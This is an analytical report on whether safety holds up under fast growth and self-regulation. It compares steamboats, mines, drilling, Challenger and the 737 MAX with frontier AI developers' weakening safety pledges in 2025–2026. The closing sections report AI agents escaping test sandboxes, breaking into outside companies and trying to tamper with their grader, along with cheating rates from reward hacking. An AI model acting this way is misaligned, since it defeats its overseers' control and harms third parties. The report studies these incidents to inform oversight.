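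Having Boeing's representatives and government inspectors alternate weeks is a good test of whether the representatives are more lenient, because both groups examine aircraft from the same production lines. But the representatives knew that the FAA was comparing them, and they may become less strict when the comparison ends. The test also can't show whether either group would find a fault as rare and well hidden as four missing bolts.

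Ortberg wants to reach 63 a month eventually, well above the rate before the crashes. He has said that the Renton factory can't build even 57 a month with its current safety and quality processes. Boeing has therefore opened another production line, in Everett, which lets it increase production without dropping those processes.

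## What the industrial cases share and where they differ

Boeing's two crashes and the airlines' long improvement in safety happened under the same federal agency, so having an outside regulator doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. The other industries vary just as much in how they grew and who checked their safety.

| Case | What grew | Who checked safety | Accident rate | Rare disasters | Strength of the evidence |
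| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western steamboats, 1825–1852 | Traffic and boiler pressure | Owners, with weak federal inspection from 1838 | Flat in the mid-1830s, then lower | Deadly explosions every year | Fair, but traffic figures are reconstructed |
| Railroads, 1889–1907 | Traffic, from about 1897 | Companies, with federal equipment rules from 1893 | Down for coupling and braking, up for other causes after 1895 | Not measured separately | Weak, with detailed rates for only three years |
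| Coal mines, 1900–2025 | Employment in some decades, productivity in others | States, then federal inspectors | Much lower, with long pauses | Several, which led to new laws | Strong on the trend, weak on its causes |
| Metal mines, 1983–2015 | Metal prices | Federal inspectors | Probably up when prices rose | Not studied | Strong on injuries, weaker on injuries per hour |
| Onshore drilling, 2003–2013 | Workforce and number of rigs | Federal agency with only general rules | Down | Not studied | Fair |
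| Offshore drilling before 2010 | Output and water depth | Mostly the industry | No reliable trend | Deepwater Horizon | One disaster, thoroughly investigated |
| Chemical plants, 1988–2010 | No test of fast growth | Code members themselves, on top of federal law | Perhaps lower at member plants in the early years | Bhopal, before the code | Disputed |
| Nuclear plants sold from the late 1990s | Output per reactor | INPO and the NRC | No sign of an increase | None | Fair, but the measures are indirect |
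| Airlines after 1978 | Traffic | FAA | Down, close to the earlier trend | Fatal crashes became rarer | Strong on the trend, but no comparison group |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–2019 | Production and the power of the flight software | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | No flight record before 2017 | Two crashes | One design, thoroughly investigated |

Neither growth alone nor the amount of inspection predicts how the accident rate changes. Injuries in metal mines increased when prices rose, despite frequent federal inspections, while onshore drilling became safer although it had little supervision.

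The length of time studied explains much of the disagreement. Accident rates rose over months or a few years in the metal mines and on the railroads, but fell over a decade or more in drilling, coal mining and aviation. The steamboats of 1833 to 1838 are the closest case to pure self-regulation under fast growth, and their explosion rate neither rose nor fell.

In both the Deepwater Horizon and 737 MAX cases, the hazard itself had also grown, because companies were drilling in deeper water and Boeing had made its software more powerful. The companies held most of the information about the new danger. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but nobody could have foreseen either disaster from the industry's routine accident figures.

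### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Accident statistics also don't show drift, in which an organisation departs from a safety standard in small steps that each seem reasonable after the last. The best-documented case preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

NASA did most of its own safety checking and was trying to grow quickly, although it is a government agency and not an industry regulating itself during a boom. In 1985 it projected 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system.

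Each of the shuttle's booster rockets consisted of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint between them. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. Gas first eroded a ring in flight in November 1981, on the second shuttle mission. A year later NASA reclassified the joint because it could no longer count on the second ring as a backup, but it kept flying the shuttle. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable as the damage recurred.

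In July 1985, after gas damaged a backup ring in another joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's flight didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

The commission's report gave many readers the impression that managers had knowingly risked safety to keep to schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she began with the same view and chose Challenger as an example of misconduct. After years of work in an archive of more than 122,000 pages, she concluded that the launch was a mistake and that the people responsible had followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that recorded an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk" also appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts, because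 NASA's procedures required engineers to judge whether the risks they couldn't remove were acceptable.

Vaughan found the same sequence repeated over many flights. Engineers discovered damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and decided that the joint could tolerate it. The next successful flight seemed to confirm their analysis, and that level of damage became the new standard. Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for this process. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had prepared these analyses.

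The warning signs were also easy to misread. Sometimes several flights after a repair had no damage, and sometimes the damage had an unusual cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine. NASA's review process made this worse by condensing the evidence. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts, but reviewers at the top level received two pages and spent ten minutes on them.

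### The night before the launch

The evening before the launch, forecasters expected it to be about 26°F at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below that temperature. One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later Thiokol recommended launching.

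Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his company had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers had too little data to prove that. The most gas had leaked past a ring on the coldest earlier flight, but gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When data are this scarce, neither side can prove its case, so the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

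*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this reversal of the burden of proof as a gradual result of schedule pressure. Lund's testimony suggests that it happened in a single evening. But the years of accepted damage probably made it easier, because NASA's managers already believed the joint had a comfortable margin.

Vaughan is persuasive about the rules, and her account explains why engineers and managers agreed for so long. She also acknowledges production pressure. In her view, both groups had come to see compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of engineering. But NASA didn't always put the schedule first, and had already delayed Challenger's launch three times and the previous mission's seven times.

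Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, had a different objection to Vaughan's account. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, since he and a colleague kept arguing after everyone else had stopped. Some people still saw the danger despite normalization, but they couldn't stop the launch.

### Rasmussen's boundary of safe operation

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries, beyond which the business fails financially, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe.

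Managers push work away from financial failure by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from excessive workloads by finding easier methods. Both pressures push work toward the third boundary. People vary how they do a job from day to day, so they keep discovering slightly cheaper or easier methods, and they stick with the ones that cause no trouble. Safety campaigns push in the other direction, but only while they last.

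Backup safeguards can make a decline in safety harder to notice. If a plant has three safeguards against an explosion and a crew disables one, nothing happens. Another crew may then disable a second without knowing about the first. How much either crew can safely do depends on decisions the other has made.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments and companies had made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, route and timetable. Each was trying to do their own work efficiently, and none could easily see how the decisions would combine. BP's time-saving choices at the Macondo well followed much the same pattern.

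The model is qualitative, so it can't predict how fast an organisation will drift or how close it is to an accident. It also doesn't identify growth as the cause of drift. BP was cutting budgets before the Texas City explosion, and NASA was short of money while it tried to fly more often. A boom may ease financial pressure but increase the workload, so it could slow drift or speed it up.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt to them and use them up. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. This is good advice when the boundary is known, but nobody at Thiokol knew at what temperature the seals would fail.

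### The problem with studying only disasters

Vaughan and Rasmussen both started from accidents that had already happened. If a thousand plants drift and ten of them explode, investigators will find drift at all ten even if it had no effect, because every plant drifted. Finding it there therefore doesn't show that it caused the explosions. We also can't learn how often drift ends in disaster by studying only the plants that exploded.

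Barkett and colleagues base their argument on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and they concede that these cases show how drift operates but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If drift is that common, most organisations that drift must go for long periods without a disaster, so signs of drift at a company are weak evidence that an accident is near.

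Knowing the outcome also distorts the evidence within a single case. Vaughan found that 15 working engineers took part in the call about Challenger, but the commission asked only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. This made the decision look more obviously wrong than it had seemed that night.

One reply from defenders of the drift explanation is that much of the evidence predates the Challenger disaster. Before each flight, NASA's engineers wrote down how much O-ring damage they would accept, so the record of a loosening standard doesn't depend on hindsight. This establishes that drift happened at NASA, but not that drift usually leads to accidents. NASA accepted risks in many other shuttle parts that never destroyed a shuttle.

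Another reply is that Vaughan predicted a later accident correctly. She warned in 1996 that NASA was again under financial strain and that the same system would produce another accident. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth. The prediction deserves some credit, but not much. The shuttle flew about 40 times from the start of 1996 through Columbia's last mission. If every flight had a constant 1-in-100 chance of disaster, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in that time would be about a third, so the prediction could easily have come true without any drift.

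The best reply relies on workplaces that were not selected for having had a disaster. Federal inspectors visited American metal mines whether or not the mines had had accidents, and found more violations when metal prices rose. This supports the first half of the theory, that ordinary firms relax their precautions under pressure.

The second half of the claim is that the loosening accumulates until something fails, but the same mines offer some evidence against it. If mines kept the bad habits they formed in a boom, their injury rates should have stayed high after prices fell. But prices from one or two years earlier had no visible effect on injuries. Equipment bought during the boom might have offset the bad habits, and injury rates may not reflect the condition of the safeguards against a major disaster. Still, the result suggests that drift can reverse.

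A better test would compare how many disasters occurred at organisations that drifted and at similar ones that didn't. INPO's inspection reports would be a good place to start because they cover every American nuclear plant, including those that never had a serious problem, but the reports are confidential.

### Which causes have good evidence

The rising cost of precautions in a boom is one cause of weaker safety that economists have measured well. The studies of metal and coal mines make the direction of the effect fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The metal-mine study also measured a safety benefit from extra cash, though with data from far fewer companies.

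The evidence for three other causes, including drift and the dilution of experience by new hires, comes more from individual cases. Dilution has some statistical support from the metal mines, but nobody has measured how much of the danger in an oil boom comes from inexperienced crews.

The third is weak outside checking. The early steamboat inspectors, the offshore drilling regulator and the FAA's representatives at Boeing all had a financial conflict of interest. These arrangements look bad partly because investigators examined them after disasters, and similar arrangements elsewhere may have worked without attracting attention. The steamboat evidence is stronger than the rest because explosions fell sharply after Congress reformed the inspections. However, other rules changed at the same time.

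Whether competition itself harms safety is still disputed. Airlines and nuclear plants faced more competition without a visible loss of safety, but competition also contributed to the failures at Boeing and Millstone. The effect probably depends on whether competition in a particular industry does more to tighten budgets and deadlines or to make breakdowns expensive, so there may be no general answer.

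### When safety held or improved

Safety held up best under five conditions, but each of them has at least one case against it.

Automatic couplers and newer drilling rigs made work safer by replacing dangerous manual tasks, and companies had commercial reasons to buy them. But new technology doesn't always improve safety. Mechanisation after 1950 didn't lower the death rate in coal mines, and Boeing's flight software introduced a danger that earlier 737s didn't have.

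**Accidents cost the firm output.** The nuclear plants that utilities sold are the best example. Millstone is the main counterexample, since the risk of a long shutdown didn't stop its owner from neglecting maintenance. What NASA's booster manager told Vaughan may help explain such neglect. He had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints, he said, because a booster with a failed parachute sank and was expensive to replace. By comparison, "we were just eroding O-rings." Losing a shuttle would cost much more than losing a booster, but it had never happened. Managers may respond more to losses they have already suffered than to larger ones they have only been warned about.

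**Firms suffered from one another's failures.** Nuclear utilities supported INPO for this reason. Chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, but their code didn't reduce members' pollution, and its effect on accidents is doubtful. A shared reputation gives firms a reason to police one another, but they still need a way to identify careless firms and penalize them.

**People could report problems outside the chain of command.** Airline pilots' confidential reports are the best example. By contrast, NASA's shuttle programme kept careful records of O-ring damage and discussed them before flights, but this wasn't enough because the people who interpreted the records were also responsible for launching the next flight.

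**An outside enforcer could stop production.** The steamboat inspections after 1852 are the clearest example. An enforcer also makes some of the other conditions effective, as the NRC did for INPO at Peach Bottom. Onshore drilling is a partial counterexample because it became safer with little supervision, though new rigs probably account for much of the improvement. Davis-Besse is a more worrying counterexample because the NRC could have closed the plant and chose not to.

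## AI developers' safety commitments under competition

Frontier AI developers faced almost no outside enforcement until 2026 and their business grew very fast, so they are a more direct test of self-regulation under growth than any industry since the early steamboats. But nobody has an accident rate for AI models that goes back to 2023, so most of the evidence is about what the companies promised and what they did.

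### How fast the companies are growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In its January 2026 update, the figure was under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but its test tasks were too short to measure much beyond that. Such growth in capability can change the hazard itself, as rising boiler pressure did.

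Demand has grown too. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Anthropic's was reportedly nearing $20 billion in early 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion by the end of July.

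David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said in October 2026 that the time between model generations was "measured in weeks" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*). Release dates support him if numbered updates count as generations. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*) and had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 by November 19. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and had replaced it twice by November 19, when Zvi's *AI #195* described Fable 5.2 as recent. Each company was therefore releasing a new version roughly every ten to twelve weeks.

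In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A month spent on extra tests can therefore use up much of a company's lead. The mines didn't face this form of the opportunity cost of safety, because copper ore doesn't become obsolete when a mine stops for a month.

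### From pledges to safety frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have both staff and outsiders test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could do. The pledges did not specify a level of danger at which a company would stop.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish the details by February 2025. No one had the power to punish a company that missed the deadline or ignored its own thresholds.

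Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its own in May 2024. In all three, the company makes conditional promises. If tests suggest that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the company must have safeguards against that use before it releases the model. Twelve frontier developers published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to an international expert report that Gallagher cites.

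*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to treaty inspections, and rates the developers' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgment, but it would be hard to argue that another of the six is weaker. The early chemical code at least obliged members to report to an association that could expel them.

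### Exceptions for competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy had allowed for a similar adjustment since October 2024.

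The clause has some logic, because blocking help with a cyberattack in ChatGPT protects few people if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But each company could treat another's lapse as permission for its own. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival limits how far it would loosen its safeguards, although companies would still be measuring their safeguards against those of the least careful one.

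Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

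Before 1852, a steamboat owner who hired a good engineer made his own boat safer but could not make the whole river safe. Similarly, an AI developer that holds back a dangerous model removes the danger from that model but not from its competitors' models. Anthropic's argument for being at the frontier therefore depends on its safety research and its influence on others doing enough good to outweigh the risk its own models add. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, and every competitor can make the same argument about itself.

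Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gives a better reason for the change. He says that a rule forcing a very costly slowdown once a model crosses a threshold creates "an enormous amount of pressure" to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. If he is right about the incentive, a company with a softer rule may assess its models more honestly. The concern is reasonable, since managers at BP's Texas City refinery signed off on checks nobody had done. The drawback of the softer rule is that a company that finds its model dangerous is no longer obliged to stop.

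In July 2024, about a year and a half before version 3.0, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors who fund billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Anthropic's decision fits the prediction, though that doesn't prove investors caused it. Anthropic's later conduct fits less well. In April 2026 it gave Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model could help hackers, according to The Straits Times (*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*). In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

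In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. So the company could still stop, but no published rule now determines when it must.

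*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines public documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition can weaken ethical oversight even where a company has formal review bodies. The mechanisms it proposes are plausible, especially that shorter development cycles leave reviewers less time. But all four companies were already competing hard and had already been in public disputes over ethics or safety. Without comparing them with companies under less pressure, the study can't show how much of the weakening is due to competition.

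### The July 2026 review

On July 7, 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) on public radio. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, including replies to its own survey, and asked seven outside experts to grade them. The experts gave each company a letter grade in six areas, which covered 37 indicators, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

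The main finding on commitments is that four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. This is a judgment about each company's policy as a whole and doesn't measure how many clauses changed or by how much.

| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
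| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The four companies that weakened their pledges also have the four highest grades. The lowest-ranked companies had promised less, so they had less to retreat from. Counting broken or weakened promises would therefore make the more committed companies look worse than those that never committed to anything. Researchers who studied the chemical industry had a similar problem, because the firms that joined the safety code differed from those that didn't.

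The overall grades are also a poor guide to change over six months. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.30 needed for a C+. The institute had added two indicators since the previous edition, on safety incidents and military use, so some companies may have lost marks for things that edition didn't count. The new indicators are a weaker explanation for xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh, since the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

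Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could well have lowered the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the published policies.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to modify, because their customers choose the safety controls. It also argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral's objection is fair for some of the indicators, but a company can still test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and has more reason to do so because it can't take the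 model back.

The same review found that frameworks had become more complete as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind now covers manipulation, models with unintended goals, and risks from using a model inside the company before release. Meta gives more detail about how it identifies risks, and Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. But although the companies described dangers better, they promised less about what they would do on finding them. The reviewers found too few measurable thresholds, and they couldn't tell who below the chief executive at Google DeepMind could halt a release.

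### Less time for tests, and late reports

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said they found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

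Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can check in hours what once took people weeks, but only for dangers somebody has already thought to test for. A one-week test, however efficient, would miss a danger that takes testers two months of exploration to discover. The old schedule would also hurt a company commercially now. With a new version every ten to twelve weeks, a company that tested for six months would release its model two versions behind its rivals.

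AI developers have published some safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August.

Gallagher describes three later cases in which a company had a relevant rule and arguably didn't follow it.

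In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, whose rate was 49%, just under the limit.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against such a model itself misbehaving. In the introduction to the safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability for which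 it had no robust test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first pointed to the older model's evaluations, then said additional tests had shown the update was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

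The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies keep their rules. As with NASA's O-ring waivers, when a rule became inconvenient, each company interpreted it so that it didn't apply, rather than openly abandoning it. The people who chose the interpretation worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

### Safeguards that companies did add

Developers have also declared their own models dangerous, which costs them money. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution for biology with ChatGPT agent two months later. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. With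 the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Karnofsky worried that a strict rule would discourage this kind of admission. OpenAI made the admission even though its framework requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level. But it did so seven weeks after its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face, when the danger would have been hard to deny.

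OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's computing, the company could do about a sixth less work with the same number of chips. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new requirements slow the pace of model releases. A company that wanted only to appear safe could have chosen less burdensome measures.

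Some companies' safety reports have become much longer. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 in March 2024 was 42 pages long, and its report on Claude Opus 4 fourteen months later was about 120. Length is a weak measure of quality, as page 29 of the Codex report suggests, but a longer report gives critics more to check. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over Codex only because OpenAI had published the admission.

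Anthropic's new policy includes dated goals, and the company has met at least one of them early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had until January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. It declared the goal complete on October 6, after comparing the system with programmes it ran between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, chose the test and judged the result. It had said it was only moderately confident of succeeding, so the goal was probably not a token one.

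Outsiders now do more of the testing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has made a similar commitment. OpenAI's assessors have access similar to that of INPO's visiting inspectors, but OpenAI chose them, and no insurer or regulator acts on their findings. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a shared body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed modelling it on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

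Separate tests of the models themselves rank the companies differently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes instead of doing a task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's larger Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. xAI does badly in both Gray Swan's tracker and the July index, while Google does much worse on cheating than its third place in the index suggests. Companies with good policies evidently don't always have well-behaved models, though a small, cheap model like Flash may not represent Google's best work.

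### Where the law now applies

AI developers are no longer entirely self-regulated. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act, and companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce severe risks under a written framework.

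These laws mostly turn the companies' own promises into legal duties. In California a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, considers this flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right standards.

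A legal duty to keep a promise can also make companies promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed policy stayed voluntary. Any company's lawyers would probably have advised the same approach, so other companies are likely to take it too.

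The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. European fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for the same company. The European Commission has been able to impose them on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Neither law settles a dispute like the one over Codex before the model is on sale.

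The federal government has been less consistent. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws, and in September 2026 he and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. But his administration also made the most forceful intervention so far. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend access to the model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it write code for exploiting software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone for 19 days, according to *The AI Landscape* (aicentral, 2026). It restored access after adding a safeguard that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

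OpenAI then limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to about twenty partner organisations at the government's request. An executive order of June 2 had invited, but not required, developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. The Commerce Department acted under a power meant for controlling exports, with no published standard for how safe a model has to be. Even so, a developer now has to consider that the government may withdraw an unsafe model, so its caution since June 2026 is no longer clear evidence of how well self-regulation works.

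## The AI incidents of 2026 and the slowdowns that followed

In July 2026, a month after the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline, OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents during a test. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task without a person approving each step. These agents broke into another company's systems. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests.

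These incidents are the AI industry's closest equivalent to a series of industrial accidents, so what went wrong and how the companies responded bear directly on whether self-regulated safety holds up when an industry grows fast.

### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents got out, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. About 95% of the agents ran a research model used only inside OpenAI.

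KTVU reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own AI was responsible. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers the incident a serious warning. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of agents that behaved just as badly but was more capable could have caused a catastrophe.

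On July 30, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. The earliest of these tests dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency, so at least one break-in may have gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test conducted by the security startup Irregular. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

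Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes a measure of exposure. If each break-in came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs. But there is no comparable figure for an earlier year or another company, so nobody can say whether that rate was rising.

### What the companies blamed

OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as an explanation, Fortune (2026) reports. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward, which may include cheating or doing something harmful to get a high score. METR, which independently investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, which fits this explanation.

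The incidents resulted from faulty test setups as well as bad behaviour by the models, which a properly sealed test would have contained. Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let its model reach the internet, and Anthropic's tests were also set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency.

These explanations don't name haste or competition as a cause. Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute, but he is describing the industry in general, not explaining any of the break-ins. Haste may still have contributed, since a company with more time might have checked its test environment more carefully. Four rivals had similar failures within a few months, which also suggests a common cause, but that cause could just as well be their similar training methods and tests as shared haste. A list of particular decisions that saved time in the AI tests, like the one investigators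 were able to make for the Macondo well, would be much better evidence that haste was a cause.

### The pauses of August and September

The companies began to slow down in August. The table lists the main steps they announced.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
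| August 31 | Anthropic | Some training environments and cybersecurity tests | Up to several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
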